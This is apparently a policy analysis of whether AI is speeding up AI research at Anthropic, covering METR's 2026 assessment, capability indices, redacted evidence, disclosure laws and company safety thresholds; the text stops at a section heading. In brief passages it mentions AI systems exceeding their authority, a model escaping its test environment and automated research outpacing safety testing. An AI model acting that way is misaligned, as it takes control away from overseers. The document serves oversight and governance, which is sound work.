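Suppose a researcher says that AI makes them 4 times as fast at coding and data analysis, and that these tasks used to take half of a 40-hour week. That work now takes 5 hours instead of 20. The other 20 hours don't change, so what used to be a week's work takes 25 hours, and the researcher is 1.6 times as fast overall.

The researcher may also be overestimating the gain on those tasks. If the error is as large as it was in METR's 2025 trial, the true gain is about 2.7 times, not 4. The estimate may also leave out time that the researcher or a colleague spends checking AI's work. The table shows the overall speed-up under each assumption.

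| Share of the week spent on these tasks before AI | AI really is 4 times as fast | AI is 2.7 times as fast | 2.7 times, plus 5 hours of extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A sincere claim of a 4-times gain is therefore compatible with a gain of 1.1 to 2.1 times for the whole job. With the equal weights for labour and compute used earlier, that would speed up software progress by between 3% and 45%. The real gain could be higher if AI also makes more valuable work possible or helps with the rest of the job, or lower if the researcher spends the saved time on things that hardly matter. Applying the correction from the 2025 trial is also a guess, because nobody has measured how much researchers at an AI company misjudge their gains from the newest models.

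A whole-job uplift of 4 is still possible, but it requires much more than a fourfold gain on some tasks. If AI makes the affected tasks ten times as fast, they must have taken up 83% of working time before AI. A company that reports a large uplift should therefore say which tasks sped up and how much of the week they used to take.

### A trial that staff might accept

METR recommends that AI companies survey more people and ask about the value of their work rather than its speed. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people doing the work. Repeating the survey with the same participants would show whether the gains they predicted match the ones they later report.

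Companies could also run better trials than METR can. Developers refused to join METR's second trial because they didn't want to give up AI. A company could compare a new model with the previous one by choosing at random which teams get the new one first. Staff would give up much less, and the company could track results that matter to it, such as whether a project reached a target set in advance. Making some teams wait a few weeks would set the company back in a race to build better models, so a regulator might have to require such a trial.

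This would measure how much more research each new model makes possible, not the total uplift compared with having no AI. Cunningham and colleagues could estimate the gain from each new model only roughly in their test for self-sustaining acceleration.

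## Establishing whether progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause

To judge whether a company's progress has sped up, analysts can score its successive models and check whether the scores are rising faster than they used to. This is more direct than relying on staff estimates of their own productivity, which can't settle the question. Analysts then have to establish whether AI is the cause, because hiring or a new training method can also speed up progress. METR attempted both at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Outsiders can check some of METR's evidence that progress sped up, but very little of its case that AI is mostly responsible.

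### How a capability index works

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over several years, since models eventually solve nearly all of it. A capability index gets around this by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch's index, the ECI, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them so that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

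Here a sets how steeply scores rise as models improve, and a model scores 50% when C equals D.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has a difficulty of 140, and a is 0.2 for both. Models with capabilities of 120, 130 and 140 would score 50%, 88% and 98% on the easy benchmark, and 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. The easy benchmark clearly separates the first two models, and the hard one clearly separates the last two. Because all three models have scores on both benchmarks, the index can place them on one scale, ten points apart.

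We can infer the order of the models from their scores more reliably than the distances between them. If a is really 0.1 for the hard benchmark, going from 12% to 50% takes 20 points instead of 10, so the same results imply twice as much progress between the second model and the third. Anyone who builds an index has to make assumptions like this. They matter most for the newest models, because those models have solved nearly everything on the older benchmarks.

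Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which includes models that it has never released.

### From a slope to an acceleration factor

To calculate an acceleration factor, an analyst fits one line to scores over time before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published results for more than one breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, the factor was 4.28. The later break left so little data for the second line that the jump to Mythos Preview largely determined its slope.

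The baseline period matters just as much. If a company's models now gain 29 points a year and used to gain 15, its pace has nearly doubled. But if those earlier years were unusually slow, and 20 points would be a fairer baseline, its pace has risen by a factor of only 1.45.

Analysts also have to choose a date for each model, and to do so consistently. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could date an unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. If employees get each model two months before the public does, dating released models by launch and unreleased ones by internal access will add two months of false progress to the end of the series.

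### Why Epoch's index looks steady

Epoch's index of released models shows no comparable change in 2026. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

The main reason is probably that Epoch's trend tracks the best model from any company, while METR's tracks only Anthropic's models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found two breaks. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled about a year later. OpenAI was ahead between the two breaks, so the overall trend shows its break but mostly not Anthropic's, because a company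 that is behind can double its pace without moving the frontier.

According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has now caught up with OpenAI and is moving faster. If that continues, Epoch's overall trend should soon get steeper too. If the overall trend stays at 14 to 16 points a year, Anthropic's acceleration will look more like the end of a catch-up period, which is how Naam explains much of it.

Epoch's index also leaves out unreleased models, but this may explain less of the difference than it seems to. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart, notes that two of the internal versions have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current pace. Anthropic's break is also visible in the ordinary ECI, without internal models. The unreleased models matter mainly because they extend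 the series beyond Mythos Preview, which helps show whether that model was a single jump or part of a steeper trend.

The two indices probably test different things as well. Benjamin Todd, founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, couldn't find a clear explanation of the difference. He guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics contributes more to the top end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. Coding skills matter less for judging whether AI is improving across the board, so a regulator concerned about many kinds of capability needs both indices.

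### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. According to thezvi, Anthropic supplied scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

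Three of those models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. When METR included them, it estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, and Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

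METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most project staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. They had not expected this result. METR's summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because diminishing returns and a dependence on compute mean that other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result is slightly more credible because it contradicted these expectations.

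METR looked for bottlenecks that could arise over the next 12 months in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of significant ones. But its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times in eleven weeks as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR wasn't confident in its final view. That view might have changed again with more time, so a regulator shouldn't treat the finding as a forecast that nothing will slow Anthropic down.

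The same summary gives reasons why the central estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high. The estimate may be too low if METR gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, or to cases where AECI has understated how much more useful a model became. It may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's emphasis on tasks that are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow.

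The index may understate Model 2's gain. The model scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress. thezvi suspects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is too low, because Anthropic built the model for internal use and may not have given it a broad range of other skills. If companies increasingly train models specifically to do research, a general index could miss the improvements that matter most for acceleration.

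### What Anthropic had already estimated

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR read a different, private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

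METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Only the threshold finding depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is far too small for these methods to measure.

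Anthropic's estimates in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, moved towards METR's figure during the autumn. thezvi reports estimates of at least 1.5 in September's card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The new estimate, which includes the recent internal models, is 1.9. All three estimates describe a trend that began in 2025, so the increase mostly reflects what analysts learned by adding more models. A regulator who saw only the three figures might mistake it for Anthropic speeding up by a quarter within weeks.

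On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its pace, according to ETV Bharat. Evidence about what is causing the trend would be the most useful addition, since outsiders already know roughly what the trend is.

### Separating AI from the other causes

METR tried to explain the acceleration by ruling out possible causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic is certainly using more compute than before, but if compute grew at its old rate throughout, that growth can't explain why progress sped up.

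Hiring was harder to rule out. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. Another said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI's help. Staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's argument that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

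The duration argument works well against a one-off gain, which lifts scores once before growth returns to its old rate, but less well against a new way of training. OpenAI's progress sped up after its reasoning models appeared and then continued at a roughly constant pace. Nobody attributed that break to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's break can't be the same change a year later.

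METR had records of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, so it may well have an answer, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR also accepts that other causes mattered a lot when the acceleration began, so the disagreement is about what has kept it going in 2026. If a new training method is responsible, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice the old rate and eventually fall as the method yields less. If AI's contribution to research is responsible, the pace could keep rising as the models improve, and other companies that use AI as heavily should speed up too.

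Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI. This could be compatible with METR's result, because METR ruled out only training compute, and spending also pays for staff, experiments and data. It pays for running AI agents too, so a company that speeds up by buying a lot of AI labour would fit both explanations.

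| Step | METR's conclusion | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the pace change? | About 1.9 times faster on AECI | They can refit the chart and compare it with ECI, but can't verify the scores of unreleased models |
| Did training compute grow faster? | No, with confidence | Only roughly, from outside estimates of Anthropic's chips and data centres |
| Did hiring cause it? | It may have helped start it | The size of the workforce, roughly, but not who contributed what |
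| Did a new training method cause it? | It may have helped start it | The timing, by comparing trend breaks at different companies |
| Was the baseline unusually slow? | Possibly, which would inflate the factor | Mostly, from scores of released models |
| How much was due to AI? | About 80% of the increase | Very little, because the figure is a subjective judgement based largely on redacted evidence |

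The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic progresses at twice the baseline rate, it would therefore progress at 1.2 times that rate without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the baseline rate implies that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.2 to 2.1. For AI alone to double the pace, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the baseline rate.

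Anthropic's August statement that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research could therefore have been correct even if the overall pace of that research had already doubled. The test in Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, is whether progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the cause, which is easier to meet than a test of whether AI alone doubled it. A regulator who writes a rule about a doubling needs to specify which test it means.

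### A single step at Mythos Preview

A sceptic could argue that Anthropic's pace of progress never changed and that Mythos Preview was a one-off, unusually large improvement. Mythos is a new family of models larger than Opus, which was previously Anthropic's largest. Introducing a larger family can permanently raise a company's scores without making its later progress any faster.

A one-time jump in scores can look a lot like acceleration. Suppose models improve at a constant 15 points a year, except for one jump of 7 points halfway through the year being studied. A single line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would have a slope of about 25 points a year, suggesting that progress is 1.7 times as fast. After another year at the old pace, a line through both years would give a factor of only about 1.3. Scores from more models therefore help distinguish a jump from a real change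 in slope, whose effect wouldn't shrink in this way.

thezvi thinks that a single step was a tenable reading of the public models, but that the internal ones rule it out. dprkay found a middle position. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope also matches METR's chart quite well. On that reading, Anthropic really did speed up, but part of the measured 1.9 comes from a gain that it may not be able to repeat. This seems at least as plausible as a pure change of slope. It would also matter in practice, since a regulator who projects 29 points a year forward would be building the jump into every future year.

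### Whether the gains reach real research

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. If AI has improved much faster at those than at messier work, the index will exaggerate how much more capable the models have become overall.

Naam makes this argument most forcefully. He notes that, among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that implies a doubling roughly every four months. He argues that success on real work inside OpenAI and Google falls far short of such projections, and that the gap is growing. In his September essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", he interpreted OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. OpenAI's longer November series, which uses an updated method, shows success rates rising considerably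 since March, so "flat" now seems too strong.

His evidence is more useful for questioning what an index score means than for deciding whether Anthropic sped up. OpenAI and Google supplied the data, and Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. A constant gap between benchmark tasks and real ones also wouldn't affect an acceleration factor, because it would be the same before and after the break. The factor would be misleading if the gap had widened at Anthropic during 2026, for instance because the company focused its training on tasks it could grade.

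Anthropic could test this by giving its old and new models the same real research tasks and asking reviewers to grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the grades improved twice as fast after October 2025, the acceleration would extend beyond benchmark tasks. If they improved at the old rate, most of the acceleration would be in skills that are easy to train and measure.

### Why these measures come late

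METR published its result thirteen months after the break it describes. Some of that delay came from deciding to investigate and doing the work, but much of it is built into the method. Suppose a company's pace doubles overnight from 15 to 30 points a year. After two months, its models will be only 2.5 points above the old trend. After six months they will be 7.5 points above it, but one unusually good model could also produce that gap, so an analyst needs several more models to tell whether the pace has changed.

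AI's effects on research also take time to show up in an index. Staff have to adopt a new model and use it to improve the next one, which then has to finish training before anyone can score it. dprkay expects a fairly long delay for this reason. The scores from October 2026 therefore reflect research that Anthropic did with earlier models, and any help from Model 4 will appear only in its successors' scores.

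If the pace is still rising, an average over the past year will also understate the current pace. An average of 1.9 times the baseline rate could come from a constant pace, or from one that started the year at the baseline and climbed steadily to 2.8 times it. These cases would call for very different responses, but fitting a single line to the year's data can't distinguish them.

METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report recommended publishing more leading indicators. The August report shows why that could help. A leading indicator in the private version already implied an acceleration of 1.97, while the public system cards still gave lower figures in the autumn. One case doesn't prove that the indicator is reliable, and forecasts are open to errors that measured scores aren't. But companies already forecast how their next models will perform, and METR saw some of those forecasts.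 A regulator could collect them before training ends and compare them with the eventual scores, which would show within a few model generations how far to trust the forecasts.

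## Obtaining evidence from inside the companies

METR's best evidence about Anthropic's pace came from records the company doesn't publish, and most of it was still not public after METR reported. To see such records, a regulator needs either a legal right to them or the company's consent. Current laws require companies to describe how they manage risk, but not to report regular figures on how much research AI does or how fast models are improving.

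### Why the best evidence is private

Companies use new models themselves before they sell them. The Indian Express reported that the three models behind the latest part of Anthropic's acceleration were still unreleased in November 2026. Outsiders who test only public models are therefore studying older tools than the ones the companies' own researchers use. Even access to the same model wouldn't show outsiders everything a company can do with it. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, points out that companies can do more with their models because they run them with vastly more computing power than the public can.

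The causes of a speed-up are also valuable to competitors. A company might willingly announce that it is progressing twice as fast but withhold the training method or the way of organising agents that made this possible, because a rival could copy it. That information would help a regulator decide whether the acceleration will last.

Security is another reason for secrecy. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such a system could subtly influence how future systems develop. A detailed public account of what these systems can reach would help an attacker.

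### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's assessment depended on access to Anthropic's records, which Anthropic gave in return for the right to redact any non-public information from the report. According to a summary that thezvi quotes, the records included sample test tasks, counts of code changes, surveys of AI's benefits by team, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also saw which staff Anthropic credited with particular advances. That should help show whether hiring or AI caused the gains, since hiring becomes a better explanation if a few recent recruits produced most of them.

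Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believes the two know more about measuring acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their help probably made it possible to finish the work in eleven weeks, but it also meant METR relied on the company it was assessing to find and explain much of the evidence.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of what METR had seen. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to the translation on uncutnews.ch. These rights prevented Anthropic from changing METR's conclusions or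 hiding that evidence was missing, but readers still couldn't check the reasoning.

METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, given the stakes. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR's own description is more ambiguous. It said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

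Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. In a fuller defence reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

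The roadmap argument is a good reason not to publish a training method, but a much weaker reason to keep the full report from a government office that can protect confidential information. It also doesn't justify removing every estimate of how much a cause contributed. A rival would learn little from a statement that hiring explained "less than a quarter" of an acceleration, but readers could use it to test METR's conclusion about AI. An independent reviewer could check whether each redaction could be replaced with a range or a general description that is safe to publish.

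### What current law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years.

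SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose research has doubled in speed could truthfully report that its current models pose little such risk without mentioning the doubling. This could easily happen. METR found that the low risk rating in Anthropic's August risk report was compatible with the company having already passed the early-warning threshold for acceleration.

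New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with the 15 days that California's SB 53 normally allows. The shorter deadline helps when a model escapes its test environment, but the reporting rule doesn't cover three months of unusually rapid research, because that isn't a safety incident.

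The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking about research automation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when assessing risk, and asks them to describe how they use a model, including to develop other models. But it sets no standard measure of that use, and companies normally submit their report on a model when they put it on the market. By then, researchers may have been using the model for months.

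Chan and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that each of these three sets of rules either fails to cover internal research use adequately or doesn't specify which indicators companies have to report. Toner and colleagues, whose workshop was hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly found that early transparency laws don't focus on signs of research automation. They wrote that the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody systematically reports AI's share of research, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much model improvement comes from ideas that AI generated.

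### Comparing the routes to evidence

Governments can obtain the missing evidence in several ways. The times in this table are rough estimates, except the one for outside auditors, which comes from METR's assessment.

| Route | What it can reveal | How fast | How a company could shade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reporting | The same measures for every company over time | Monthly or quarterly, plus preparation time | Choose favourable definitions or change them between reports |
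| Outside auditors | Whether records support the company's claims | About three months | Select which records and staff the auditors see |
| Embedded evaluators | Changes in research practice as they happen | Days to weeks | Keep sensitive projects out of their reach |
| Securities filings | Spending, staffing and risks that matter to investors | Quarterly, and sooner for some major events | Use broad spending categories and general warnings |
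| Whistleblowers | Facts that the company has concealed | Immediately, or never | Limit how many staff know the whole story |
| Legislative subpoenas | Existing documents and sworn testimony | Weeks to years | Negotiate a narrow request or fight it in court |

Standard reporting is the only one of these routes that would let a regulator compare companies routinely, but the comparison depends on precise definitions. Suppose a company spends $400 million on research compute in a quarter: $100 million to run AI agents, $200 million on experiments that agents launch and $100 million on experiments that people launch. It could truthfully say that AI accounts for 25% of its research compute if it counts only running the agents, or 75% if it also counts the experiments they launch. If it switched from the first definition to the second, it could appear to have tripled its automation.

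Reports also arrive late. If a company has 30 days to report after each quarter ends, the regulator may not learn of a change made on the first day of the quarter until four months later. A company progressing at twice the baseline rate will have made eight months' worth of progress by then. Regulators therefore need more than quarterly reports, such as immediate notice when a company gives a new model to most of its researchers.

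Outside auditors can test whether a company's figures support its claims. METR did this with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out of the public version. Reviewing a company's reasoning doesn't give an auditor a say over what the public sees unless the terms of the audit include it.

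METR also depends on the companies to keep granting it access. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A law giving accredited auditors a right of access would remove that dependence and let them request records that a company hadn't offered.

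Embedded evaluators work inside a company continuously, so they can notice when researchers start delegating a new kind of decision to AI. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators as part of its proposals for slowing the pace of development. McCandlish says this is separate from METR's assessment, which began earlier, but he cites the assessment to illustrate why evaluators are a good idea. Chan and colleagues compare the role to the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. Both agencies have legal powers. Evaluators invited by a company may see just as much as their inspectors, but what they can do about it depends on their agreement with the company. The agreement should at least let them report concerns to a regulator without the company's approval.

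Evaluators with long-term access may come to share the assumptions of the research team they work beside every day. Regulators can reduce this risk by rotating evaluators between companies, although companies will worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival.

Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue over misleading statements. Filings could therefore provide audited figures for research spending, which outsiders now have to estimate. But companies wouldn't have to disclose how much of that spending pays for AI agents unless it affected their prospects. A company can also warn that AI "may" accelerate its research long after it knows this is happening.

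Whistleblowers can reveal that a company has misled outsiders. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer without that role who knows only that research has sped up may not be protected. Lawmakers could fix this by making it a breach to misstate or omit acceleration figures, and by protecting any employee who reports it.

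A legislature can subpoena documents that a company doesn't want to release. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argues that Congress should see METR's full report. This would be an unusually easy case, because someone has already collected the evidence and written it up. Legislators can't subpoena measurements that a company never made, and subpoenas take too much political effort to serve as routine monitoring.

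### Reasons to overstate and understate acceleration

Fast progress attracts investors because it suggests better products and a growing lead over competitors. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing in history, KSL reported. Fast progress also helps companies recruit researchers, many of whom want to work where progress is fastest. A company therefore has reason to show investors and potential recruits the most dramatic measure it can defend, such as the number of hours its agents work.

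The same progress can oblige a company to take stronger precautions if a law or its own safety policy requires them above some rate. It may also alarm the public or lead politicians to demand restrictions. A company reporting to a regulator therefore has reason to emphasise uncertainty and the work that people still do. METR said Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL. The private version was closer to METR's estimate. The difference shows how much a company's disclosures can depend on the audience, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since uncertain researchers may prefer cautious wording in public.

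In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own acceleration threshold. Such a statement can both attract investment and trigger obligations, which makes it more credible than one that does only one of these. A regulator should compare what a company tells investors, safety auditors and the public about the same period, and ask it to explain any differences. This would work best if the company had to use the same definitions for every audience.

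Voluntary disclosure may also discourage openness. METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic, so the company that allowed the most scrutiny received most of the bad publicity. Its competitors may conclude that it is safer to reveal less. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that new measures should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and should cost little if the risks of automated research turn out to be small. A short, mandatory report from every leading developer would probably meet both conditions, particularly as many of the records already exist.

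### The evidence governments need

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an introduction to research automation on 30 November 2026. The *Technical primer* warns that faster development could outpace governments' and companies' ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safety measures. To tell whether this is happening, a government needs to know how often significantly better models appear and how long it takes to test them. If testing takes eight weeks and a new internal model arrives every twelve, testers have four weeks to act on the results before the next model replaces the one they tested. If models arrive every six weeks, each is replaced before its tests finish.

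AISI also notes that each generation of AI shapes the next more strongly as AI does a larger share of the work. Figures on speed don't measure this influence, so a government also needs evidence about which parts of a new model's code, training data and safety tests came from earlier models, and whether people could still check those parts.

Toner and colleagues divide the indicators worth tracking into measures of broad AI capability, tests of skill at AI research, and signs of how far automation has progressed inside companies. Outsiders can collect much of the evidence in the first two groups for released models, but companies hold nearly all of the third. Workshop participants concluded that collecting existing indicators more systematically would give a considerably clearer picture. They also warned that new data might not settle the main disagreement, because people make different assumptions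 about how AI research works. If AI did 80% of the research, for example, one expert might expect runaway progress soon, while another might expect the remaining 20% to prevent it.

Chan and colleagues propose reporting that would directly address some of those assumptions. Companies would report how much they spend on human researchers, on compute for experiments and on compute for AI systems doing research. Economists need this split to estimate the returns to research effort. The proposal also covers bottlenecks, gains in algorithmic efficiency, AI's role in important decisions, and incidents involving internal systems. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the idea has some support inside the companies that would have to report.

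### A minimum reporting list

The list below combines proposals by Chan, Toner, Sarma and their colleagues, and adds items based on METR's experience at Anthropic. No single source proposes it in this form. Each leading developer would report confidentially to a regulator every quarter, publish a version with sensitive figures given as ranges, and let an independent auditor check both versions against the developer's records.

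- **Pace:** scores on a fixed set of tests for every model in wide internal use, including unreleased ones, with the date when most researchers got access. A new model would require immediate notice.
- **Spending:** the amounts spent on research staff, on compute for experiments, and on running AI systems that do research.
- **Automation:** the share of research tasks that AI leads or completes alone, and the share of experiment compute that it directs, under definitions common to all companies.
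- **Sources of progress:** gains in algorithmic efficiency, and an estimate of how much came from AI-generated ideas, new staff and new training methods.
- **Bottlenecks:** the company's view of what is limiting its research most, and what would change that view.
- **Human control:** the high-stakes decisions in which AI had a significant role, the actions it may take without approval, and any incidents in which it exceeded its authority.
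- **Consistency:** any change in definitions, with results under both the old and new versions, and an explanation of any difference from what the company told investors.

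## Comparing the thresholds already in use

Regular reports from companies are only useful to a regulator who has decided which figures should trigger action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already set their own thresholds for AI research automation in their safety policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat a doubled pace of progress as a warning sign, but they measure it against different baselines. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, one day after it published a document saying that its newest model had not met it.

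### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold applies to any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests for it only in AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there, the field is easier to assess, and faster AI research could quickly bring about the other dangers the policy covers.

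Anthropic can meet the threshold by either of two routes, replacement or acceleration. The replacement route applies if its models could do all the work of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, even if Anthropic doesn't replace anyone. A model that made 95% of that work ten times faster wouldn't qualify, although it would roughly double the pace of progress under the equal weights for labour and compute used earlier. The acceleration route is therefore likely to apply first.

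For the acceleration route, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity. The trend, if it continued, must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy sets no minimum duration for the doubled pace.

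Cotra summarised this test using only the comparison with the past, and on that basis she thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 6 November. The test also compares progress with what it would be without AI, which makes the threshold harder to meet. METR's estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is short of a doubling if the policy is read literally. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy how it would estimate the rate without AI, and the method could easily determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

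### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic warns that meeting this threshold is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, effective compute grows 81-fold. If training compute still grows threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of normal software progress in one. With equal weights for labour and experiment compute, that requires about nine times the research labour. If researchers only became twice as productive, efficiency would grow about 4.7-fold and effective compute about 14-fold, for an acceleration factor of 1.2. A company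 could therefore truthfully announce that AI had doubled its researchers' productivity while still being far from this threshold.

### How Anthropic's definition changed

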